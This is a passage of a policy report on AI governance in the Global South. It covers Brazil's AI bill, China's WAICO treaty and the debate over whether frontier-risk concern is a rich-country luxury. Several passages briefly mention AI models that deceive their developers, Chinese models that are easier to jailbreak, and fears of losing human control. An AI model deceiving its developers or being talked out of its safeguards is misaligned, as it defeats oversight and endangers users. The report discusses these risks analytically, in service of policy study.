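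The bill sorts AI systems by their likely effects on people's lives and fundamental rights, with different rules for each level, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported on the day of the vote. Vilela, a columnist in Brasília, describes four levels. Systems of "excessive" risk would be illegal, including those that predict crimes or that select and attack targets without human intervention. High-risk systems would carry the heaviest duties. Companies could be fined up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2% of their revenue in Brazil for each violation.

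Senators agreed on this text only after almost 200 amendments. One of them would have removed some systems used in the courts from the high-risk list, according to a rapporteur's report from Brazil's Senado Federal. The digital-rights alliance Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) objects that police could still use live facial recognition in public places under exceptions with no clear safeguards. It also wants to delete a phrase that makes one of the bans depend on the developer's purpose, because purpose is hard to prove. For companies, the bill might create unpredictability instead of the predictability it promises, according to a commentary in the business newspaper Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026).

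The Senate's text also covers powerful general-purpose models. It defines "systemic risk" as potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights, as quoted in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*, a submission to the Chamber of Deputies (Batista, 2025). Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to document its tests and any risks it could not remove, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers would also have to pay copyright holders, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026).

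This definition depends on harm to rights, while the Seoul ministers' statement focused on what a model can do. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would surely count, since life is a fundamental right. But a developer could concentrate on bias and false information, where harm to rights is easiest to show, and do little about weapons. The developer would also run the tests itself. Even so, the makers of frontier models would have binding duties, which neither India nor the AU has proposed.

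The bill is not yet law, and its progress has been slow:

- 17 March 2025: the Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.
- May to September 2025: a special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings, as Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted.
- 9 June 2026: the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote. He said that deputies were still drafting their version and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).
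- July 2026: Congress delayed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).
- 1 October 2026: the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, as Senado Notícias reported in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

Brazil's AI bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies, according to Caldero's article of 5 November. Deputies may change the duties for general-purpose models, so the Senate's version is only a guide to what Brazil might adopt.

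An unfinished text, two chambers that had to agree and an approaching election would be enough to delay most bills. There is also some evidence that the development-first narrative caused the delay. In June 2026 the bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill with incentives for data centres, as Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. But Ribeiro refused to put the incentives into the AI bill, so he was not trading the AI bill for the incentives.

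Deputies also supported other technology regulation. In June a Chamber committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, including human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In early December the full Chamber passed a competition bill that would allow stricter antitrust treatment of Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple, Amazon and Meta, as The Rio Times reported in *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026). Startupi notes that Brazil's electoral court had already imposed strict requirements for the 2026 campaign that companies had to meet immediately.

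Brazil therefore refutes the strong version of the claim. Its government used the language of development abroad while its legislators wrote binding rules at home, and the executive supported those rules with a companion bill to create a national AI regulatory system. Commercial interests may explain which rules move fastest. The competition bill targets five American companies and might help their Brazilian rivals, but the AI bill would also bind Brazilian banks, hospitals and start-ups.

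### Texts, money and enforcement

| | African Union | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated priority | Development, prosperity and investment | Innovation and wide use of AI | Inclusion and less inequality at the G20; protection of rights in the bill |
| Binding duties | None at continental level | No AI law; platforms must label AI-generated content | Election rules; the AI bill would add duties and fines |
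| Testing capacity | No dedicated institute in any African country in 2025 | A safety institute with little money and no power to block models | Developers would test their own models under the bill |
| Treatment of severe risk | Marginal | Guidelines list loss of control and national security but set no duties | Duties for models with "systemic risk", defined by harm to rights; a ban on autonomous weapons |

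The African Union, India and Brazil all put development first in international meetings, but their policies at home range from a strategy without legal force to a bill that would impose fines. A government's development-first narrative is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will regulate AI, but a better predictor of which kind of risk it will address. Binding rules in India and Brazil, whether in force or proposed, deal mainly with deployment risk, and the only duties specific to powerful models are in a bill that has not yet passed.

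Comparing documents can make governments look more capable than they are. Iluobe and Selvan rate 13 of the 14 African strategies as "substantive" because they describe ways to carry out and monitor the plans. A strategy can earn that rating even if nobody has been hired to do the monitoring, and Iluobe and Selvan think the safety language probably goes beyond what the institutions can deliver. India's budget shows that the money for addressing risks can differ greatly from what a government's list of risks would suggest. No comparable breakdown is available for most African strategies.

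AI strategies and laws also don't always show what governments already do. In July 2024, with no AI law in place, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train its AI, and lifted the order only after the company agreed to changes. Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, four months before it published a national AI strategy. Kenya was still the network's only African member in 2026, so a study of strategies alone would have missed the continent's main formal link to frontier testing.

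## China's training, technology and treaty offers to developing countries

Kenya, the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, also signed the treaty founding WAICO in July 2026. WAICO is the most formal of several offers China has made to developing countries since 2023. All of them rest on the development-first narrative. China tells poorer states that access to AI is a central problem of AI governance, then offers to provide that access.

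### From an initiative to a treaty

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its short list of principles includes a stronger voice for developing countries, equal weight for development and security, and opposition to technological monopolies. This first offer from China also covers safety, calling for humans to keep control of AI and for tests that reflect a system's level of risk.

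The General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311 without a vote on 1 July 2024. It calls on states to help developing countries build AI capacity and to provide a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a mild objection to American export controls. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and the United States supported it. Like the American resolution in March, it covers only non-military AI and does not require any country to provide funding.

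In September 2024 China published a capacity-building action plan that promised ten training courses for developing countries by the end of 2025. That December, China and Zambia launched a "group of friends" at the UN, an informal caucus of states that support international cooperation on AI capacity-building.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference. Officials called the proposed body a "useful supplement" to the UN, which would remain the main channel for AI governance, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that no country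 formally announced it would join for almost a year, after which 29 signed on one day.

*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes China's move from exporting infrastructure and technical standards towards remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance. The form of China's proposals has changed a great deal, from principles to a treaty, but its offer to developing countries has changed much less and still consists mainly of training, technology and a say in the rules.

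### What the WAICO agreement provides

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, reviews the agreement article by article. The agreement gives WAICO four purposes: making human-centred AI available to all, widening cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, closing the AI divide, and jointly addressing risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching suppliers with buyers, building capacity, coordinating rules and technical standards, and supporting open-source development.

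WAICO has two organs, a Council of member states that makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council must seek consensus first, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If all 37 states that had signed by the end of July ratify the agreement, a quorum will be 25 members, and 17 of them could outvote the other eight. China could therefore lose a vote, and its influence is more likely to come from hosting the Secretariat and providing much of what WAICO distributes.

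WAICO members will pay annual contributions on a scale that follows the classes of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency with a separate class for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider each member's level of development and ability to pay. The agreement sets no amounts. WAICO can also earn revenue from its projects. It can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes, so a Chinese AI company could finance a WAICO project.

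Any state can apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and a member can leave with a year's notice. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that WAICO could start with very few members and stay that small. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published. China was the first signatory to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), so two more ratifications were then needed.

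Safety is one of WAICO's four purposes, but the functions Magliveras lists do not include testing models, collecting incident reports or setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The power to coordinate "governance rules" could cover all of these if members wanted it to. He thinks WAICO might even produce legally binding principles, which the UN's two new AI bodies cannot do. But China's state broadcaster, CCTV, said that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints or limits on any country's AI development, and named capacity-building as the priority. That would reassure a government worried about losing control of its AI policy, but not one that wanted mandatory testing, although much depends on which constraints count as unnecessary.

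### Who signed

| Region | Founders, 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Togo |
| East and southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania |
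| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

The names come from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing by a European project that follows Chinese standards, and they agree with the other records. The founders include the 10 African and 12 Asian states that TNW counts, and the six former Soviet states in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). All eight later signatures appear in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November EconoTimes referred to 38 founding members, so another state may have signed after July, but its name is unclear. The Congo on the list is Congo-Brazzaville, not DR Congo.

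SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 states cover nearly half of the world's land and population. Both shares are closer to 40%, and China alone has more than two-fifths of the 37 states' population. Support is thinner within the groups China says it is responding to. Only 29 of the G77's 134 members and 13 of the African Union's 55 signed in July. Nigeria, Egypt, Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia did not sign.

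India is the only one of the five original BRICS countries outside WAICO. It sent a mid-level delegation to the Shanghai conference but did not sign, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer that the staff of India's World prepared with AI assistance. The magazine attributes the decision to worries about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to the state of India-China relations. A columnist in The Week suggests "security concerns" and adds that India may not want to join something that looks like an alternative to Western frameworks. These are plausible inferences by commentators, not the Indian government's stated reasons. India also hopes to supply AI to the Global South itself, and had joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance five months earlier.

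India is absent even though its government uses nearly the same language as China's about access, national choice and AI for all. That language therefore doesn't explain why Belarus is a founder and India is not. Security and rivalry evidently mattered more. Alliances don't fully explain the list of founders either, since Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia also work closely with Western governments.

### Promises and delivery

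China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised in Shanghai that China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, set up AI application centres with six regional and multilateral groups, and promote the use of its Mazu weather-warning system in 30 countries.

| Offer | Promise | Evidence of delivery by November 2026 | Still unclear |
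|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier courses | Ten by the end of 2025 | No confirmed total | Number and seniority of the people trained |
| New training | 5,000 places over five years | Too early to judge | Length, level and cost of courses; whether non-members qualify |
| Application centres | Centres with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, Latin America's CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS | None confirmed | Sites, staff and budgets |
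| Weather warnings | Mazu in 30 countries | No confirmed total | Which countries, and who pays to run it |
| Computing power | No amount among Xi's three promises | No confirmed amount | Whether it would be a gift, a loan or a sale |
| Open-weight models | Support for open-source development | Many releases by Chinese companies | How much of the use is in developing countries |

Five thousand training places, spread evenly over the G77's 134 members, come to about 37 per country, or seven or eight a year. That could make a real difference to a small ministry that has to write an AI law or buy a system for its hospitals, but it won't produce a workforce of engineers. The courses may also differ greatly in value, since a two-week study tour and a master's degree could each count as one place.

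Open-weight models are the only part of the offer that China has clearly delivered on a large scale. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt the models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all released such models, at a fraction of the cost of closed American systems. India's World cites usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers access many companies' models. In the last week of June 2026, Chinese models there processed 25 trillion tokens (fragments of text), 78% more than American ones. But this figure covers only one marketplace, leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly or run models on their own machines, and does not show how much of the traffic came from developing countries.

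Countries don't have to join WAICO to get China's AI models. Indian start-ups use them to save money while their government stays outside. Staying out has not brought India much closer to independence in AI. It spent only 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees allocated for AI in the year to March 2026, according to India's World. The models are the most valuable thing China supplies, but they give governments almost no reason to join because they are available without membership. Governments that did join presumably wanted training, better relations with China or a say in the rules. Others could have more reason to join if China begins to restrict what its companies release, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on some AI technologies.

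### "Development and security"

Chinese officials usually mention development and security together. Xi did so in Shanghai, where he promised to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", and Fu Cong did the same at the Security Council in September. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it can cover a model that deceives its developers, a hacker who steals the model or a chatbot that criticises the government. A minister in Barbados and an official in Beijing can therefore both endorse this language while worrying about different risks.

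In opposing monopoly, China treats exclusion as one of the dangers of AI. In Shanghai, Xi criticised the "overstretching" of national security and opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". He also called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). If the main danger is that a few countries keep AI to themselves, supplying it widely becomes a safety measure as well as a development policy. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), similarly describes WAICO as treating safety and governance as a matter of distributing capabilities.

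The argument is partly right, because a health ministry that can't run or inspect an AI system can't check whether it is safe for patients. But the argument fails for the most severe risks, because spreading a model that can help design a pathogen does not make anyone safer. Blablová also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak, or talk out of their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could help by encouraging tougher testing. It would be well placed to do this because its members are likely to use these models, but Xi's three promises do not include tougher testing.

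### Public good, market or political model

António Guterres attended the signing ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. The best argument for seeing WAICO as a public good is that other suppliers have done so little. The UN, for example, still has no fund for capacity-building. TNW reports that an Asian diplomat told Reuters China "has been making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity-building. An opinion piece in Asia Times argues that, for countries used to following rules, an invitation to help write them is worth accepting even if China's interests shape it, but that WAICO should be judged on what it delivers.

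Others think China is mainly looking for votes and customers. Blablová expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN and more ways to sell its AI. So far, she thinks it mostly brings together projects that China was already running country by country. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University compares WAICO with the Belt and Road, since wider use of open-source models may require new infrastructure across the Global South. The economist Alicia García Herrero, also writing for CEIAS, sees open weights as a way to make Chinese systems the world's default and take pricing power from American companies. She doubts that this will be profitable, because a company can't charge much for something anyone can download.

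Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 is more worried about politics. He argues in the same collection that China promotes "cyber sovereignty", a state's right to control its own internet and information, with little regard for human rights law. WAICO can spread that idea without replacing any existing forum. It can train officials, coordinate standards and build networks until Chinese practice seems normal, and members can then promote it elsewhere.

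These readings are compatible, since a free course can teach useful skills and win a vote. The commercial and diplomatic motives have the most evidence, because WAICO's functions include matching suppliers with buyers and coordinating members' rules. Caster's mechanism is believable but remains a prediction, because WAICO had not started work when he wrote. The course materials would be good evidence for or against it, since they would show whether officials learn to audit welfare algorithms or to filter political speech. Open weights also complicate his case, because a government that runs a Chinese model on its own servers can retrain it, and China can't switch it off. However, few poor countries have the staff to do much retraining.

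### The American counter-offer

The United States began its own export drive three days before Li Qiang proposed WAICO. An executive order of 23 July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The government then supports the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. At the New Delhi summit, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the aim was to "make sure the world uses the American AI stack."

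The American offer is more openly commercial, and its great advantage is hardware, since China has trouble getting enough advanced chips even for its own laboratories. But buyers have to trust American policy to stay the same. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to India's World. Blablová thinks such episodes make China look like the steadier partner. Dependence on China also carries risks, especially for a country that builds its public services on both Chinese cloud computing and Chinese models.

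The Washington Examiner opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents a 2 September statement by G20 innovation ministers as the start of a better offer than WAICO. The ministers agreed on pro-innovation policies and worker training. The statement is a weak example because China joined the consensus and most developing countries do not have their own seat in the G20.

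A developing country doesn't have to choose between Chinese and American offers. CCTV reported that joining WAICO would not affect members' cooperation with third parties, and nothing obvious stops Kenya from training officials in Shanghai and buying American cloud services. Competition between the two powers may bring better terms. As announced, neither offer depends on support for frontier-risk measures, so a government can accept both without taking a position on testing or pacing.

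### Whether signatories changed their position

Many of the signatories already agreed with China. In September 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, adopted a declaration on AI. The text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* names the leaders of Belarus, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. They welcomed the UN resolution on capacity-building, China's action plan and the group of friends, according to GMT8 Press (2025). All nine countries signed the WAICO agreement within eleven months. India, the group's tenth member, is missing from both lists. If Belarus or Tajikistan now uses Chinese wording on AI at the UN, WAICO can't be the reason, because their leaders were using it before WAICO existed.

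The less aligned signatories are a better test. In September 2026 the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan backed the Nordic call for mandatory testing of frontier models, even though their governments had helped found WAICO two months earlier. These three countries are about 10% of the 29 founders, the same as the share of all UN members whose leaders backed the call at its launch. Pakistan's Ishaq Dar, who was open to pacing when he spoke at the Security Council, had signed the WAICO agreement in person. Nigeria, which complained of "paranoia", had not signed it.

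Shared phrases are weak evidence of Chinese influence. The leaders of Bangladesh and DR Congo used almost the same line about an AI divide, but neither country had signed on to WAICO. Pakistan probably supports a China-led initiative more because of its alliance with China than because of WAICO.

Two months is also a short time for a position to change, and WAICO had not trained anyone or supplied anything when these leaders spoke, so their speeches can show only the effect of signing, not the effect of receiving help. A fairer test would compare the votes of Kenya and Zambia on testing and incident reporting with those of Nigeria and Ghana after several years of courses.

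## Is concern about frontier risk a rich-country luxury?

Officials in Kenya, Zambia, Nigeria or Ghana have to spend time on frontier risk before their countries can vote on testing or incident reporting. People who call concern about frontier risk a luxury think those officials should work on something else, because only rich countries have the resources to make it a priority.

### Who makes the charge

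The most senior of them is Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist. In his foreword to the Bank's August 2026 report on AI, he tells developing countries to "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity. He is more worried that they will arrive late to another technological revolution. He points out that Britain's income per person was about four times India's when the Industrial Revolution began and ten times India's by 2000.

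Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University, makes a similar case in *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism*, published in D+C. A researcher with two decades of fieldwork in places such as Brazilian favelas and Indian classrooms calls pessimism "a privilege for those who can afford to despair" in an essay for Imminent, the research centre of the translation company Translated.

In his foreword, Gill lists job losses, dependence on foreign technology, misinformation and political repression as risks of AI. He wants poorer countries to leave only the catastrophic risks to others, and most African AI strategies already take roughly this approach.

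His advice is influential because many of these governments borrow from the Bank, and some helped shape the report. Its advisory panel included Nigeria's communications minister and the top civil servant in India's IT ministry. A month after publication, Nigeria's vice-president complained at the UN of "paranoia", though the Bank may have been reflecting Nigeria's views as much as shaping them. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa endorsed mandatory testing that same month, so they evidently did not leave the subject to rich countries.

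### Needs, delay and influence

The strongest version of the charge combines three claims that need separate answers: scarce officials and money should go to known needs, delay causes deaths, and poor countries can't change what frontier developers do.

The claim about known needs is right about large spending. According to the World Bank, nearly nine out of ten 10-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read a simple text. A government in that position has better uses for its money than studying whether a model might deceive its developers. But mandatory testing would put most of the cost on the companies that build frontier models, and a government can support it with a signature and some of a diplomat's time. The claim is therefore a good reason for Zambia not to build a frontier-testing laboratory, but a poor reason to oppose tests that someone else pays for.

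Delay is the more serious moral objection. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an IMF staff paper on sub-Saharan Africa, cites a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits in Kenya in which AI support was associated with 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. If other clinics have to wait for such a tool, some of their patients will suffer as a result.

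But neither testing new frontier models nor pacing their development would take away existing tools. Many of the World Bank's best examples are also small and cheap. The Rori tutoring system in Ghana works by text message and produced nearly a year of mathematics learning for as little as $5 per student. The objection is stronger over the longer term, because cheap models often build on earlier frontier ones. If frontier development slowed, the tools available to a Ghanaian school in 2030 might be worse.

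For a health minister who wants AI in clinics sooner, unreliable power and limited internet access are probably much larger causes of delay than safety tests in California. Around half of sub-Saharan Africa's population lacks reliable power, according to Schindler and colleagues, and only 38% of people in Africa used the internet in 2024.

The claim about influence is true of most countries acting alone. Zambia can't make an American company test its models, though it might have some influence as part of a coalition. It can also prepare for what companies release, for example by keeping offline copies of hospital records.

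The claim that Zambia has no influence on frontier developers is also hard to reconcile with the claim that delay would lead to deaths. Zambia's support for pacing could only lead to deaths if it slowed developers down, which would require some influence over them. Someone who makes the luxury charge therefore can't consistently make both claims.

Some African commentators reject the idea that concern about frontier risk is a rich-country luxury. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion piece in Rwanda's main English-language daily, The New Times, complains that discussion of AI's dangers remains underdeveloped in much of the Global South.

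### Hope and worry in the surveys

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that people in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI than people in rich countries, but not much less worried. This is at odds with calling concern a luxury, which suggests that people in poorer countries don't share it.

| Survey | Response | Richer countries or regions | Poorer or mixed countries and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
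| Melbourne Business School | Benefits of AI outweigh the risks | Advanced economies 38% | Emerging economies about 50% |
| Ipsos, 2026 | AI products and services make me excited | North America 29%, Europe 39% | Latin America 56%, Asia-Pacific 64% |
| Ipsos, 2026 | AI products and services make me nervous | North America 65%, Europe 50% | Latin America 47%, Asia-Pacific 52% |
| Pew, 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | US 50%, Italy 50%, South Korea 16% | Brazil 48%, India 19% |

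Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) has the most useful figures here because it asks about excitement and nervousness separately. Excitement varied widely between regions, while nervousness was nearly the same everywhere except North America. Latin Americans were much more excited than Europeans and almost as nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) adds that the same people often feel both. These regions are only a rough guide to income, since Asia-Pacific includes Japan and Australia.

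Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* also finds that views of the risks are similar across countries, although more people in emerging economies expect and report benefits. It reports that the public expects both national and international regulation.

Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries, including 28,333 adults outside the United States, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question doesn't measure how strong these feelings are, so someone who is very excited and very worried gives the same answer as someone who feels a little of each. "Equally" was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries, according to New Space Economy, which also gives the national figures in the table. These figures follow no simple pattern by income, with Brazil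 close to the United States and India close to South Korea.

Pew also found that more people trust their own country to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. That fits what many Global South governments say about wanting to help make the rules. But people who trust their government to regulate AI don't necessarily want strict regulation.

Only one of these surveys comes close to asking about frontier risk. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, as GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears. Nigeria had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society better, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO does not break down the fears by country, so it is unclear whether Nigerians share the worry about control.

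Brazil is among the most hopeful countries in this poll and among the most concerned in Pew's. The two polls asked different questions, and people can consistently expect AI to improve society while worrying about its place in daily life. Still, a politician could quote either result alone and give a misleading picture of Brazilian opinion.

How pollsters recruit people also affects the results. For its Google-commissioned *Our Life With AI 2025 Survey* (2026), Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries, using online panels and "river sampling", which recruits people while they browse the web. In Nigeria or India, such a sample excludes everyone who is offline and overrepresents educated city dwellers. Pew interviews people face to face in both countries. Its respondents with less education tended to be more concerned, according to IT-Online, so online panels probably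 understate worry in poorer countries. But Pew also found low concern in India, so sampling can't be the whole explanation. Some Indians may have heard too little about AI to be worried.

Younger people seem especially hopeful. Researchers writing for the South African technology site Stuff surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in low- and middle-income countries, and nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education. However, optimism may be weakening among adults generally. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose in many countries between 2022 and 2025, but in 2026 Ipsos found that it had fallen in 17 of the 28 countries it had also surveyed a year earlier.

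The surveys therefore count against the idea that only people in rich countries worry about AI. They don't show that Kenyans or Brazilians want their governments to put frontier risk ahead of clinics, because respondents to these questions never had to choose between the two.

### What AI might add to growth

The luxury charge depends on how much poorer countries stand to gain. The figure of about 4% for sub-Saharan Africa comes from Schindler and colleagues, who multiply three quantities for each sector of the economy:

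productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × share of users who adopt it × saving on each task

They weight the results by the size of each sector, add them up, and then allow for the extra investment that higher productivity would attract. Under current conditions, productivity rises by only 0.2% over ten years, and GDP by 0.4%. The 4% belongs to a high-adoption scenario:

| Step | Added after ten years (percentage points) |
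|---|---|
| Productivity gain under current conditions | 0.2 |
| AI spreads to more sectors | 0.3 |
| Faster adoption | 0.8 |
| Larger gains in farming | 0.8 |
| Extra investment | 1.9 |
| Total effect on GDP | 4.0 |

The 4% is the total gain by the end of the decade if governments improve electricity, internet access, skills and regulation. It isn't a forecast, and without those improvements the gain would be a tenth as large. The estimate could be too low, because it leaves out new scientific discoveries and most of the effect on education. It could also be too high, because Schindler and colleagues mention a separate analysis in which knock-on effects elsewhere in the economy subtract about 0.1 percentage point a year. They call this limited, but it would remove roughly a quarter of the gain in the high-adoption scenario.

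The World Bank's claim about a century of development in a decade comes with similar conditions, and the Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) adds stronger institutions and quick action by governments. Gill's foreword applies the claim to medical, legal, educational and farming services. Training enough doctors takes generations, but an AI tool might bring some of their knowledge to a village much sooner. The claim is plausible for some services, but it doesn't mean incomes will grow ten times as fast, so it doesn't contradict the IMF paper. The Bank acknowledges that definitive evidence of AI speeding up economic growth is hard to find.

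The two institutions disagree more clearly about jobs. The Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk and could make 16.2% more productive. Schindler and colleagues put about 13% of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa at significant risk of replacement and expect almost 10% to benefit. The estimates use different methods and cover different countries, but an African finance minister would draw different conclusions from each.

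The poorest countries may gain the least from AI. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) describes a World Bank report from June in which the bank's economists warned that debt and weak investment leave these countries little capacity to build the infrastructure and skills they need.

### How much delay would safety be worth?

Some arithmetic helps to show when the luxury charge holds. Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year and AI adds 4%, or $4 billion, every year. Suppose it also faces a single 10% chance of an AI disaster that costs 5% of one year's output, or $5 billion. The 10% is hypothetical, and the 5% is a threshold from some models of catastrophe.

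The expected loss is 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million. A government that cares only about the average outcome should pay up to that much to eliminate the risk. Since $500 million is an eighth of what AI adds in a year, the government should accept a delay of up to six and a half weeks in receiving AI's benefits.

| Assumption | Expected loss avoided (% of one year's output) | Longest delay worth accepting |
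|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.5 | 6.5 weeks |
| The chance of disaster is 1% | 0.05 | 4 to 5 days |
| The safety measure removes only half the risk | 0.25 | 3 weeks |
| AI adds 0.4% a year instead of 4% | 0.5 | 15 months |
| The 5% loss recurs every year for ten years | 5 | 15 months |
| The disaster costs 50% of one year's output | 5 | 15 months |

The calculation leaves out discounting and treats a dollar lost as equal to a dollar gained. For poor households without savings, a loss usually hurts more than an equal gain helps, which would justify a longer delay. The calculation also excludes deaths from the disaster and from the delay.

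In the base case, it would be right to call a frontier-risk measure a rich-country luxury if it kept AI out of a poor country for years, but not if it delayed nothing there, as when a developer tests a new frontier model before release while clinics keep using the old one.

Even a little influence could be worth using. If this country's support for a testing rule lowered the chance of disaster from 10% to 9.9%, the expected benefit to the country alone would be $5 million. That is about twice India's entire five-year budget for Safe and Trusted AI, and far more than it costs to send a diplomat to a meeting. Nobody knows whether one country's support would lower the risk that much.

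### Does safety spending help development?

Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, call the choice between safety and growth a "false dichotomy". They argue that safety is often a precondition for lasting development because people won't use AI they don't trust and investors prefer predictable rules. They also suggest that investing in safety now could, in extreme scenarios, lead to exponential growth, a much stronger claim than their examples support.

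*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes how robust security helped persuade Kenyans to use the mobile-money service M-PESA. This is good evidence that security can help a product spread, but weaker evidence that governments should spend money on AI safety, because a payments company already has a commercial reason to prevent fraud.

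Wiaterek and colleagues' nuclear example is ambiguous too. The Philippines spent over $2 billion on the Bataan power plant, which never operated, and they blame a failure to consider local risks. Earlier safety work might have saved the money. But someone who sees concern about frontier risk as a rich-country luxury could reply that the country paid for a power plant and got no electricity.

The case for protection against cyberattacks is much stronger. In 2022, a ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP, nearly half the loss in the hypothetical disaster above. Backups and a team that can respond to attacks would be useful whether or not the attacker used AI. Wiaterek and colleagues also put the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but these figures can't both be right, because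 $4.12 billion is well under 1% of the continent's GDP.

Testing the AI that public services buy also brings development benefits. The World Bank reports that in Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests, which wastes money and patients' time. Yet only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. More than half of the government agencies the Bank surveyed in low- and lower-middle-income countries had no way to evaluate how well their AI performs. Wiaterek and Perlo recommend testing models in local languages and measuring AI's effects on informal work, both of which would help a ministry decide what to buy.

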